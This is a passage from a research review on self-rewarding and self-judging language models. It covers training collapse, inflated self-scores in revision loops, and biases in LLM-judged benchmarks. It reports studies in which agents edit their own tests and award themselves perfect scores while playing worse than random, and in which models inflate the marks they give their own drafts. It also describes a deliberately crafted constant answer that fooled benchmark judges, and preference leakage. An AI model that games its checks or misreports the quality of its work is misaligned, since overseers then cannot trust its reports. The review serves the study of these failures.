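Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies on the DAPO problems. The first was to stop training early. An answer key for just 1% of the problems was enough to decide when to stop, because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test. The second was to use labels from the original model's votes, fixed before training. This kept training stable and gave similar accuracy, much as frozen judges did in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. The last was to train on only the easiest third of the problems, which prevented collapse for three passes and gave accuracy comparable to that of answer-key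 training on the full set. They could select the easy problems without an answer key by using the share of votes for the most common answer as a measure of difficulty.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) takes the reward from a different version of the question and separates the reward from the model's latest weights. Both changes make it harder for the model to raise its reward with a trivial answer.

### Bonuses for rare answers

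Collapse can also remove a correct minority answer from the samples, so no judge can select it. Developers try to prevent this with exploration, which is any addition to training that keeps the model's answers varied. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how strong exploration has to be. In their analysis of a single problem, weak exploration always ends in collapse, and strong exploration always leaves the probability spread over many answers. Between these there can be a range where the outcome depends on how concentrated the answers were at the start.

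One way to encourage exploration is to add a bonus of −c × log(share), where share is the fraction of samples that gave the same answer. Near collapse, when G − 1 of the G samples agree and one differs, the vote favours the common answer by 1 and the bonus favours the rare one by c × log(G − 1). The bonus therefore outweighs the vote if c is above 1/log(G − 1), which is 0.51 for eight samples.

The threshold is higher if the developer adds the bonus too late, after the algorithm has scaled the rewards. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, divides the rewards for each problem by their standard deviation. For seven rewards of 1 and one of 0, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division triples the advantage of the common answer. A bonus added afterwards must be about three times as large to have the same effect.

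Hwang and Hwang tested the bonus on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 128 MATH-500 problems. For half of them, the leading answer was initially wrong. With c at 0.6 and the bonus added before the division, at most 2% of the problems they tracked had collapsed by the end, compared with 66% to 79% without the bonus. At least one of 32 samples was correct for 71.0% of problems, up from 56.1% without the bonus. But single answers were correct 36.5% of the time, compared with 48.1% without the bonus and 35.4% before training.

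More variety helps only if something can pick out the right answer. When a separate scoring model chose among 32 solutions, it chose correctly on 56.9% of problems for the model trained with the bonus and 52.6% for the one trained without it. It chose correctly on 60.3% for the untrained model, so both kinds of training made this selection method less accurate.

Hwang and Hwang prove that, in the single-problem model, exploration that treats all answers alike preserves their ranking. It can keep a correct minority answer available, but cannot move it to the top. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises majority voting for discarding everything except the most common answer. Using all the vote shares recovers some of that information, but the shares still reflect which answers the model already tends to produce.

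### What the convergence guarantees cover

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* takes an answer's log-probability as the reward. Its guarantees are more optimistic because they show that repeated rounds overcome a poor start. The paper measures the starting model's quality by κ₀, the average over all prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. A high κ₀ means the model spreads its probability widely. If the most likely answer has probability 0.5 for half the prompts and 0.01 for the other half, κ₀ is (2 + 100)/2, or 51.

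In a single round, a model with a high κ₀ can fail no matter which self-rewarding algorithm the developer uses. Over T rounds with n examples each, the share of prompts on which the top answer has a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about:

1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

This leaves out logarithmic factors. The constant c is the lowest probability that any top answer has in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top answer and its nearest rival. The starting model appears only in the second term in the brackets, which shrinks exponentially as T grows. The remaining error falls in proportion to 1/√n.

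The theorem therefore guarantees that the model becomes confident. It does not refer to the correct answer, so a model that gave a wrong answer a probability of 0.93 would count as a success for δ = 0.1. The constants c and γ must also stay above zero in every round, so the proof assumes some of the stability it is meant to explain. Connecting confidence to quality would require evidence that the model's top answers are right. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers lacked a formal framework for when majority-vote labels are reliable.

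### Checks by execution or proof

A reward that depends on the answer itself can reverse the model's preference. If a checker in the earlier example rewarded the right answer, the same formula would raise that answer's probability from 0.35 to 0.59, then 0.80, then 0.92. The probability would also rise if it started at 0.01, though more slowly, as long as the model sometimes produced the answer.

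He and colleagues argue that such checks can support longer training because they do not change with the model. A compiler, for example, applies the same rules throughout training. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding one. A program can test a proposed integral at a few points, run code against a set of tests, or verify each step of a formal proof. Scores can still inflate when a check misses errors, for example when incorrect code passes an incomplete set of tests. Many tasks, such as giving advice, have no equivalent check.

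*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds evidence from an outside tool to the vote, so a less common answer that the tool supports can beat a popular wrong one.

He and colleagues tested the advantage of easy checking on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters wrote an expression, then checked it when prompted and answered true or false. This answer was the reward. Both models became more accurate than when the reward was average log-probability. The share of correct rewards fell around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own checking, but then recovered and stayed above 50%, while true accuracy kept rising.

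The smaller base model learned with only one of the two versions of the checking prompt. The instruction-tuned version of that model learned with both prompts, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

He and colleagues present this as a case of external reward, but the model being trained judged its own answers, and no program checked the arithmetic during training. The result is better seen as evidence for self-judgement on tasks where checking is easy. Longer training might still end in collapse, as it did for Rentschler and Roberts.

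## Repeated self-revision without training

In a self-revision loop, the model's weights stay fixed and only its context, the text it reads before writing, changes between rounds. The context includes the latest draft and the model's own marks and criticism. If the model praises vivid description in its feedback, the next draft is likely to contain more of it, just as overoptimisation through weight updates makes rewarded features more common. The effect disappears when the conversation ends unless someone saves the result.

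### The essay experiment

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested whether such a loop can raise scores without raising quality. They had a model revise each of 23 personal college application essays five times. The same model acted as both author and judge, with different instructions for each role. The judge gave written feedback and marks out of 10 for grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, plus an overall mark. The author then rewrote the essay. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models.

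They also collected two sets of marks that had no influence on the revisions. One came from paid annotators with a background in the humanities, who used the same rubric. Three of them graded each version, and none saw two versions from the same run. The other set came from a second judge, which used the same model and rubric but received one essay at a time, without the earlier drafts or feedback.

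GPT-3.5, the judge in the revision loop, gave the original essays marks similar to those from human raters. Over the five revisions, its marks rose well above the human marks and then levelled off, while the human marks fell at the last revision. Grammar and punctuation was the only criterion on which both sets of marks kept rising. On the others, human marks stalled after one revision or eventually declined.

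The judge without the history gave marks that stayed close to the human marks, which suggests that the loop caused the inflation. Both judges were GPT-3.5 and read the same essays, so a bias towards its own polished prose would have led both to overrate the later drafts. Only the judge that had seen the earlier rounds did so. The comparison does not show which part of the history mattered. The judge may have raised its marks because the author followed its advice, or it may have treated each new version as an improvement by default.

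Pan and colleagues also varied whether the author and the judge each saw one or three earlier rounds. When both saw the same number, the judge's marks clearly diverged from the human ones, and the gap was larger with three rounds. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that a shared history leads the two roles to misread the rubric in the same way. However, each combination used only 23 original essays, so the experiment could have missed a smaller gap.

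Pan and colleagues also suggest that the author and judge share blind spots because they are the same model. The second judge complicates this explanation because it was also the same model but did not overrate the essays.

In one published GPT-3.5 run, marks rose after small edits. The first revision mostly rephrased the original, for example by changing a plain statement about heavy rain to one about trudging through it, and the mark for detail rose from 5 to 8. The second added some adjectives and two closing sentences about leadership, and the mark for depth rose from 7 to 9. The author then returned the essay unchanged, and the mark for detail fell from 9 to 7, which must have been due to random variation or the longer history.

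GPT-4 showed less inflation. Human marks lagged behind the judge's in the middle rounds but were rising by the end. This may mean stronger models are less prone to inflation, though comparing two models can't establish a trend.

### Self-bias over ten revisions

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured self-bias, which they define as the average difference between the score a model gives its own output and the output's true score. They tracked it over ten revisions in six models, using translation, maths problems and writing a passage that used about 30 given words. Self-bias generally grew with revision.

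The translation test covered four languages, including Yoruba and Igbo, for which models have relatively little training text. Scores ran from −25 to 0, with 5 points deducted for each major error and 1 for each minor one. The true score usually came from an automatic comparison with a reference translation, but a graduate student also marked a sample of 50 Yoruba translations. Measured against the student's marks, GPT-4's self-bias grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, while the translations did not measurably improve. GPT-3.5's self-bias grew only from 19.6 to 21.9, but the maximum possible was 25.

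In one example, GPT-4 translated a sentence about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic but no longer were. Its first translation described four rats that had developed diabetes. GPT-4 then revised the translation twice, changing "At this point" to "Currently" and then to "Presently", but left the errors in place. Its own score for the translation rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score stayed at −11.

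The loop's acceptance rule explains part of the growth. It kept a revision only if the model's own score improved, so the recorded score could never fall, even if quality did. If all ten revisions were exactly as good as the first draft and the scores differed only by random, normally distributed error, the highest of the 11 scores would be, on average, 1.59 standard deviations too high. Xu and colleagues found a similar effect when models chose among separate translations without revising them. Llama 2 7B's self-bias was 8.8 points with one candidate and 20.9 when it picked the best of 32. Selection cannot explain the essay results, because each new essay version replaced the last regardless of its score.

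Revision did make the translations more fluent and easier to understand, according to a separate automatic metric. Grammar and punctuation similarly improved steadily in the essay experiment.

The translations became more accurate when the feedback came from outside the model. Xu and colleagues used a feedback model that had access to the reference translation and reported the location, type and severity of each error, but not the correction. With this feedback, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini all improved steadily. In the mouse example, the human score rose from −11 to −1 in two revisions. The method isn't a practical way to translate, because it requires an existing reference translation, but the results show that the models could fix many of their errors when the feedback identified them.

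### Self-correction, debate and voting

Revision uses several model responses, so a fair comparison gives any alternative method the same number. The simplest alternative is a majority vote among separate answers. This is also self-judgement, but it has no later rounds in which errors can build up.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested models that reviewed and revised their own answers up to twice, without being told whether those answers were correct. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% for GPT-3.5, from 95.5% to 89.0% for GPT-4 and from 62.0% to 36.5% for Llama 2 70B. Earlier studies had reported gains, but they used the answer key to stop revision once an answer was correct. With that rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 84.3%. Accuracy cannot fall under this rule, because the model revises only wrong answers.

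They then tested debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read one another's answers and revise their own. They compared it with voting on the full GSM8K test set:

| Responses per question | Debate | Voting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

A single answer was correct 76.7% of the time. With nine responses each, debate improved on this by more than 6 points and voting by 11.5. The second round of debate added nothing, whereas three more votes added almost 3 points. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate helps mainly because it draws on several answers, and that the criticism contributes little. They did not compare voting with single-model revision using the same number of responses, but revision did worse than a single unrevised answer, so voting could have beaten it without improving on a single answer.

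An incomplete first instruction can also make revision look useful. In one earlier study, a model had to write sentences using a list of words, but only the feedback step made clear that it had to use all of them. When Huang and colleagues repeated this test, revision raised coverage of the words from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they stated the requirement at the start, the first drafts covered 81.8% of the words, and revision lowered coverage to 75.1%.

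### Results with newer models

Later studies have tested whether reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, are better at revision. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave 34 models 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law and the humanities, and up to four chances to revise each answer. GPT-4.1 checked each answer against a list of about ten requirements, and an answer passed only if it met all of them.

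Without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate rose from 29.5% to 31.3% and GPT-5's from 27.5% to 29.1%. DeepSeek-R1's fell from 8.1% to 7.9%, and no model gained more than 2.6 points. The models could stop whenever they judged an answer finished. On average they stopped between the third and fourth turns, when most of their answers still failed.

The main difficulty was finding the faults. When the researchers told models which requirements they had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4%. When Gemini 2.5 Pro saw the full list of requirements but not which ones it had missed, it reached 75.8%. That score probably overstates its ability to correct itself, because many of the lists came from reference answers and may have revealed parts of those answers. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that open-weight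 models often recover from errors planted in their reasoning. Models can therefore notice some mistakes, but a planted error may be easier to spot than one the model made itself.

Revision works better when answers are easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to revise their answers once. The clearest gains came on logic problems in which the model sets variables to true or false so that a formula holds, and can check a solution just by substituting the values. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, by contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. The study did not compare revision with voting, so extra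 samples alone might have produced some of the gains.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted repairs and new errors separately for 29 open-weight models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K and in 9 of 26 on a causal reasoning benchmark. If a is the initial accuracy, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and h the share of correct answers that it spoils, then:

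change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

Llama 3.1 8B started at 17.4% accuracy on GSM8K. When it revised its answers, it repaired 35.0% of the wrong ones and spoiled 19.1% of the correct ones, for a gain of 25.5 points. At the same rates, a model that started at 80% would lose 8.3 points, and one that started at about 65% would break even. A revision step that helps a weak model can therefore harm a strong one, unless the strong model is also better at leaving correct answers alone.

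Llama's starting accuracy is suspiciously low. In one re-run of self-rewarding training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 53% on GSM8K before the first round. Formatting may explain the low score. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) attributes nearly all the variation in self-correction results among small and medium-sized models to formatting. The grading program marks the first response wrong because it can't find the final answer, and the revision merely states that answer more clearly. If that happened here, the 25.5 points overstate the improvement in reasoning.

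Zhang also trained classifiers to predict from the first answer whether a revision would help. On BoolQ, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. The classifiers learned from answers already marked right or wrong, so this gain relied on outside information, and Zhang treats it as exploratory.

In reasoning models, revision without feedback still adds little on open-ended problems, but it can help considerably when the model can check its answer. These newer studies measure accuracy, not the scores that models give their own drafts, so they do not test whether reasoning models inflate those scores as GPT-3.5 did.

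### Agents that accept their own changes

An agent is a model that acts through software, for example by running programs or editing files. Some agents rewrite their own prompts, tools or code and keep the changes that pass a test. These changes persist after the conversation ends, so mistakes can build up over many rounds even though the model's weights stay the same.

Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, studied agents that also write the test. Seven models each wrote programs to play five Atari video games. In each of ten rounds, the agent could edit both the program that played the game and the tests that scored it. The researchers measured actual play separately and never showed the agent the results. GPT-5.5 gave itself a perfect score in every game:

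| Game | Random play | GPT-5.5's program | Human reference | GPT-5.5's self-score (0 to 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 7.4 | 30.5 | 1.00 |
| Pong | −20.7 | −21.0 | 14.6 | 1.00 |
| Space Invaders | 148.0 | 271.8 | 1,668.7 | 1.00 |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 0.0 | 42,054.7 | 1.00 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 879.0 | 6,951.6 | 1.00 |

Across the models and games, all 35 final self-scores were at least 0.70, yet 15 of the programs played worse than random. Six of those 15 were in Pong, where random play is within a third of a point of the worst possible score. Some agents also lost abilities they had gained. In one Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program scored 17.6, dropped to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while its self-score stayed near 1.

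These scores are self-judgements, but poor tests may explain only part of the gap. The hidden evaluation also changed how the games behaved, for instance by sometimes repeating the previous action. An agent could have tested its program accurately under normal conditions and still overestimated its score in the hidden evaluation.

Requiring the tests to become stricter did not reliably help, nor did requiring the program to beat a trivial opponent. Guo and colleagues then added an outside check that compared each new program with the current one on hidden games. The agent saw only whether the check had accepted the change, and the previous version was restored if the new one did clearly worse. On Breakout, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's average final score from 7.9 to 30.0 and GPT-5.5's from 7.4 to 15.2. Showing agents the check's scores lowered the average for several models, which suggests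 that the agents began to optimise for those scores too.

In a smaller comparison that gave every method the same number of attempts, much of the benefit came from being able to reject a change. Four models averaged 7.7 on Breakout without protection, 13.9 when the agents' own tests decided whether to restore the previous version, and 15.4 with the hidden check. Self-written tests can therefore prevent some damage, although they worked much less well for several models in the main experiment.

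Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on what an agent can achieve with its own evidence. Let α be the probability of rejecting a harmless change and β the probability of accepting a harmful one. Then:

α + β ≥ 1 − D

D measures how different the available evidence looks for good and bad changes, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. If D is 0.1, the rate of accepting bad changes and the rate of rejecting good ones add up to at least 90%, so at least one of them is 45% or more, however carefully the agent reasons. An outside test helps only if it makes good and bad changes easier to tell apart.

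### When the outside test is wrong

Harmful changes can also pass outside tests. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a loop that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. One rewrite deleted the grading criteria. The judge stopped producing usable ratings, so the software filled in a default from the middle of the scale. The loop kept the change, without using the model's opinion of its own work, because the default happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the judge's ratings had been.

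*When Better Gets Worse* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies a subtler problem, in which a fixed outside test works as intended but the situation changes once the agent adopts an update. Such a test needs what the paper calls improvement fidelity, meaning that changes that raise the test score should also improve performance in use. The paper cites the Atari study as a related failure, but none of its results concern self-judgement.

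A test can be accurate overall and still lack this property. Suppose 100 strategies have true scores evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the test scores them all correctly except that it swaps the scores of two neighbours. Its average error is 0.0002. But if the agent keeps proposing to replace the better of those two with the worse one, the test is wrong about every proposed change.

Simulations of two simplified poker games and a third game with several players covered 90 decisions about which update to adopt. In 51 of them, none of the updates the test ranked highest was among the actually best options. The main difficulty was that other players responded. In one poker experiment, 2.5% of the updates the test favoured made the agent worse when opponents had one step to adapt, compared with 51.7% when they had eight.

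More realistic tests require more resources, so Wang and colleagues propose running them only on the updates where the result is most likely to change the decision. With two such tests per decision, the average loss from choosing the wrong update in one poker game was 0.009, compared with 0.046 when the updates to test were picked at random. The method made almost no difference in the other poker game, and the result for the third game was too uncertain to tell whether it helped.

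## How benchmarks scored by language models pass on the inflation

Developers of self-judging chat models report most of their gains on benchmarks with another language model as the judge. AlpacaEval 2.0, the source of the best-known results for self-rewarding training, Meta-Rewarding and DICE, is typical. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe the procedure:

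1. The model answers 805 fixed instructions, which represent what people asked an early chatbot.
2. The software pairs each answer with a stored answer to the same instruction from GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, and randomises the order.
3. GPT-4 Turbo, now acting as the judge, gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better.
4. The average of the 805 probabilities is the win rate.

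With only three instructions and probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the win rate would be their average, 40%. There is no answer key, so a factual error lowers the score only if the judge detects it and gives it some weight.

### Shared tastes

A self-rewarding model can raise its AlpacaEval score without training on GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts if it makes some of the same errors as GPT-4 Turbo when judging its own answers.

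In the earlier best-of-four example, the chosen answer averaged 0.73 for quality and 0.73 for error. If a benchmark judge's errors have the same spread as the model's, and a correlation of ρ with them, the benchmark shows an expected gain of:

0.73 × (1 + ρ)

With ρ at 0.5, the gain is 1.10, and a third of it is error. So the benchmark can still repeat part of the inflation even when the two judges are different models that often disagree. Some overlap is likely because developers train on similar web text and often on the outputs of one another's models.

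Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, tested the extreme case, in which the same judge both improves the results and scores them. They reordered the results of search systems from a 2024 competition using Umbrela, a tool that rates the relevance of each passage with a language model. Human assessors' labels confirmed that the reordering helped. But when Umbrela also scored the results, twelve systems got above 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 under the human labels. Umbrela and the human assessors disagreed about which system was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice the rate for the original systems.

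### Length control

The easiest shared preference to measure is the one for longer answers. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50.0% to 64.3%. When they asked it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%.

To calculate the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues fit a regression to the judge's verdicts on each tested model:

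probability of a win = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The logistic function converts any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The model term represents the general difference between the tested model and the reference, and the instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The length term is:

φ × tanh(difference in length ÷ standard deviation of that difference)

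Here φ measures how much length affects the verdicts on this model, and the tanh function makes each extra sentence count for less as the difference in length grows. After fitting the regression, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions.

Suppose that, for one instruction, the model term is −0.5, the length term is +0.5 and the instruction term is 0. The predicted probability of a win is 50%. Removing the length term lowers it to 38%.

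The adjustment made scores depend much less on length. GPT-4 Turbo's score now ranged only from 41.9% with concise answers to 51.6% with detailed ones. The adjustment also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models closer to the human ranking on Chatbot Arena. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement fell just short of conventional statistical significance.

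The correction sets only the length term to zero. If a model learns to use more headings and lists, a friendlier tone or more confident wording, any benefit stays in the model term and counts as quality. Some of the effect of length may stay there too, because the regression estimates φ from how a model's results vary with length across instructions. If all the model's answers are longer than the reference by a similar amount, the regression has little variation to work with. The correction could also remove credit for real quality, because some answers are longer for good reason. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that comparing answers as if they had the same length is a simplifying assumption.

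One entry on the March 2024 leaderboard suggests how much inflation may remain after controlling for length. Snorkel AI had trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model using a separate judge, and the entry used the best of 16 answers. Its raw win rate was 34.9%, compared with 15.8% for a 2023 version of GPT-4, but its answers were more than twice as long. Length control brought the two almost level, at 30.0% for the Snorkel model and 30.2% for GPT-4. The small model may have been as good as GPT-4 on these fairly simple instructions, but it may also have learned other habits that raise judges' scores.

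Dubois and colleagues point out that the regression can include other features. Style control adds terms for formatting features such as headings, lists and bold text, which are easier to count than tone or confidence. LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, also applies style control to human votes, and its *Arena-Rank* includes an example.

### Judge scores and concrete measures

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) compared a judge's scores with results on 19 tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety that have known correct answers. The judge's scores came from Arena-Hard, where GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers to 500 prompts with those of an older GPT-4. One experiment measured the effect of adding DPO to Llama 3 8B models fine-tuned on three different datasets.

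| Fine-tuning data | Arena-Hard score | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

The Arena-Hard score more than doubled for Magpie and nearly tripled for Tulu, while knowledge scores fell in all three cases. The changes in instruction following were within the margin of error. Safety improved by 5 points for Magpie but hardly changed for the others. These models did not judge themselves, but the pattern resembles that of the first self-rewarding models, whose chat scores doubled while their accuracy on most answer-key tests fell.

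To find out what the judge responded to, Feuer and colleagues altered the answers of the strongest Magpie model, this time with the cheaper GPT-4o mini as judge. Changing one important fact in each answer reduced the score by 13%. Making the answers as short as possible reduced it by 63%, and an irritating, sarcastic tone reduced it by 96%. The sarcasm affected every sentence, though, whereas the factual change left most of each answer intact. The experiment also had no human raters, who might have marked the sarcasm down heavily too. Still, if an important error lowers the score by only 13%, training on that score puts little pressure on a model to remove such errors.

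The abstract says that judges' preferences "do not correlate" with the concrete measures, which is a stronger claim than some of the paper's figures support. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two large collections of tests with correct answers. Eight models are too few to distinguish correlations of this size from zero, or to show that there is no relationship. Human votes on Chatbot Arena did not track the two collections much more closely, correlating at 0.65 and 0.68, so part of the gap between judge scores and correctness comes from what people themselves prefer in a chat answer.

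### A constant answer at the top of the leaderboard

A high score does not even require a model. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted the same text for every instruction, and it answered none of them. On AlpacaEval 2.0, its length-controlled win rate was 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time. Its raw win rate was 76.9%, which length control raised because the text was short. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard, about the same as the best verified model, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

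The researchers had designed the text to deceive the judge. Constant answers that simply praised themselves won less than 1% of the time, so GPT-4 Turbo did not reward all nonsense. A self-rewarding loop is unlikely to produce an effective exploit by accident, particularly if it never queries the benchmark's judge. Its answers still address the question, but they may become a little longer, tidier or more assured with each round. This drift is much less dramatic than a deliberate exploit but harder to notice, because a polished answer with a mistake in it may convince people as well as the judge, while anyone who reads the constant answer can see that it is worthless.

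Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark without deceiving anyone about what an individual answer says, and replacing the judge with people does not prevent this. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on the answers. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then changed its policies and added the publicly released version.

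### Preference leakage

A model can acquire a judge's preferences from its training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase for the inflation that results when the benchmark judge is related to the model that supplied the data. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a smaller student model on each set of answers. They then compared the students in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, using both students' teacher models as judges.

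The preference leakage score measures how far each teacher's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two teachers' win rates for that student. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 10 points, or 20%, above the average. The score averages this relative excess over both students.

For students based on Mistral 7B, the score was 23.6% with GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers and 16.4% with Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% with GPT-4o and Llama. Results for Qwen2.5-14B were similar. Because the measure compares two judges with each other, it cannot detect a bias they share, so GPT-4o and Llama may still be biased despite the near-zero score.

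Leakage was weaker when the judge was less closely related to the model that produced the data. These are the scores for the Mistral students trained on answers from GPT-4o and Gemini, or from models that had learned from them:

| Relationship between the judge and the data's source | Preference leakage score |
| --- | --- |
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The source had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
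| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same developer, older series | 2.8% |

The teacher models could not reliably identify their students' answers, but a small classifier trained to do so named the right student 82% of the time, so the students had evidently learned recognisable patterns. Li and colleagues then had another model rewrite the answers to remove those patterns. The score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the rewrite removed the original style, and to 9.8% when it removed the original formatting. Changing only the wording had a smaller effect.

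The most relevant figure for self-rewarding training is the 5.2% score for DPO, where the teachers only chose between pairs of answers. The score was much higher when the students learned to reproduce the teachers' writing. But the experiment covered a single stage of training, and repeated rounds could strengthen a preference that a model has inherited. This may have happened in DICE, because its starting models had learned from GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback and a GPT-4 model judged its main results. Feuer and colleagues also used UltraFeedback for DPO, so leakage may explain part of their Arena-Hard gains.

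### Agreement with human preference

Even so, judges' verdicts are not arbitrary. A rank correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena would be impossible if GPT-4 Turbo's preferences had little to do with people's. Li and colleagues cite a similar figure, 0.967, for Arena-Hard. Feuer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena among their eight leading models, which were presumably harder to tell apart.

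However, a high correlation across a leaderboard can hide serious errors about individual models. If two rankings of 38 models are identical except that one places a single model eight places too high, their rank correlation is still 0.992. Eight places is how far the Snorkel entry fell under length control. A benchmark can therefore rank models well in general and still overrate the few whose developers optimised them against a judge.

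Self-rewarding experiments compare a model before and after training that favours whatever scores well with a judge. Dietz and colleagues raise a related objection to validating judges on older systems. A judge's agreement with people about those systems does not show that it will assess new ones correctly, especially if the new ones use language models differently.

### Retired judges and new scores

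By December 2026, no one could reproduce the standard AlpacaEval 2.0 score through OpenAI's own service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, the benchmark's judge, in March 2026. The stored reference answers still work, but new verdicts require a different judge. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* dates the last official leaderboard update to December 2024. The *alpaca eval* page for the EvalScope software still lists the retired model as the default judge, and the software does not support length control.

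Arena-Hard has changed more. Version 2.0 has 500 difficult prompts, about half on coding and half on maths, and 250 creative writing prompts. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, reports that the official judge is Gemini 2.5 with style control, with GPT-4.1 as an alternative. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-4.1 in January 2027. The reference answers to the difficult prompts come from OpenAI's o3-mini. A reference model that wins or loses almost every comparison reveals little about how the other models differ, and *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) argues for a middling one.

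Changing the judge can move scores by more than the gains researchers report. Dubois and colleagues had three judges compare the same models against GPT-4 Turbo. Mistral Large's win rate was 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus and 45.5% with Mistral Large itself. All three judges still ranked the five models in the same order.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, found less agreement among newer judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro and three Claude models scored the answers of ten models. On AlpacaEval, the judges he compared ranked the models similarly. On the original Arena-Hard, Gemini and the two Claude Sonnet judges disagreed on the order of 18% to 29% of model pairs. Only Gemini ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which may be self-preference. Ayyagari cautions that a length limit cut off some Arena-Hard answers, which affects these comparisons. On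 MT-Bench, Gemini's scores averaged 9.58 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged 7.64. That difference is about four times the 0.47-point gain that Yuan and colleagues reported after two rounds of self-rewarding training.

Other benchmarks show that the effect of changing the judge depends on the task. *UniCoRn* (2026), which tests ways of shortening and reordering documents before a model answers questions about them, compared judges from two Chinese developers. The rank correlations between their results ranged from 0.93 to 1.00 across 14 datasets. Many of the questions are factual, which leaves less room for taste. In *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark of personalised assistants, replacing one OpenAI judge with another lowered most models' scores on answerable questions. The rank correlation was 0.66 on those questions and 0.91 on the benchmark's calibrated accuracy measure.

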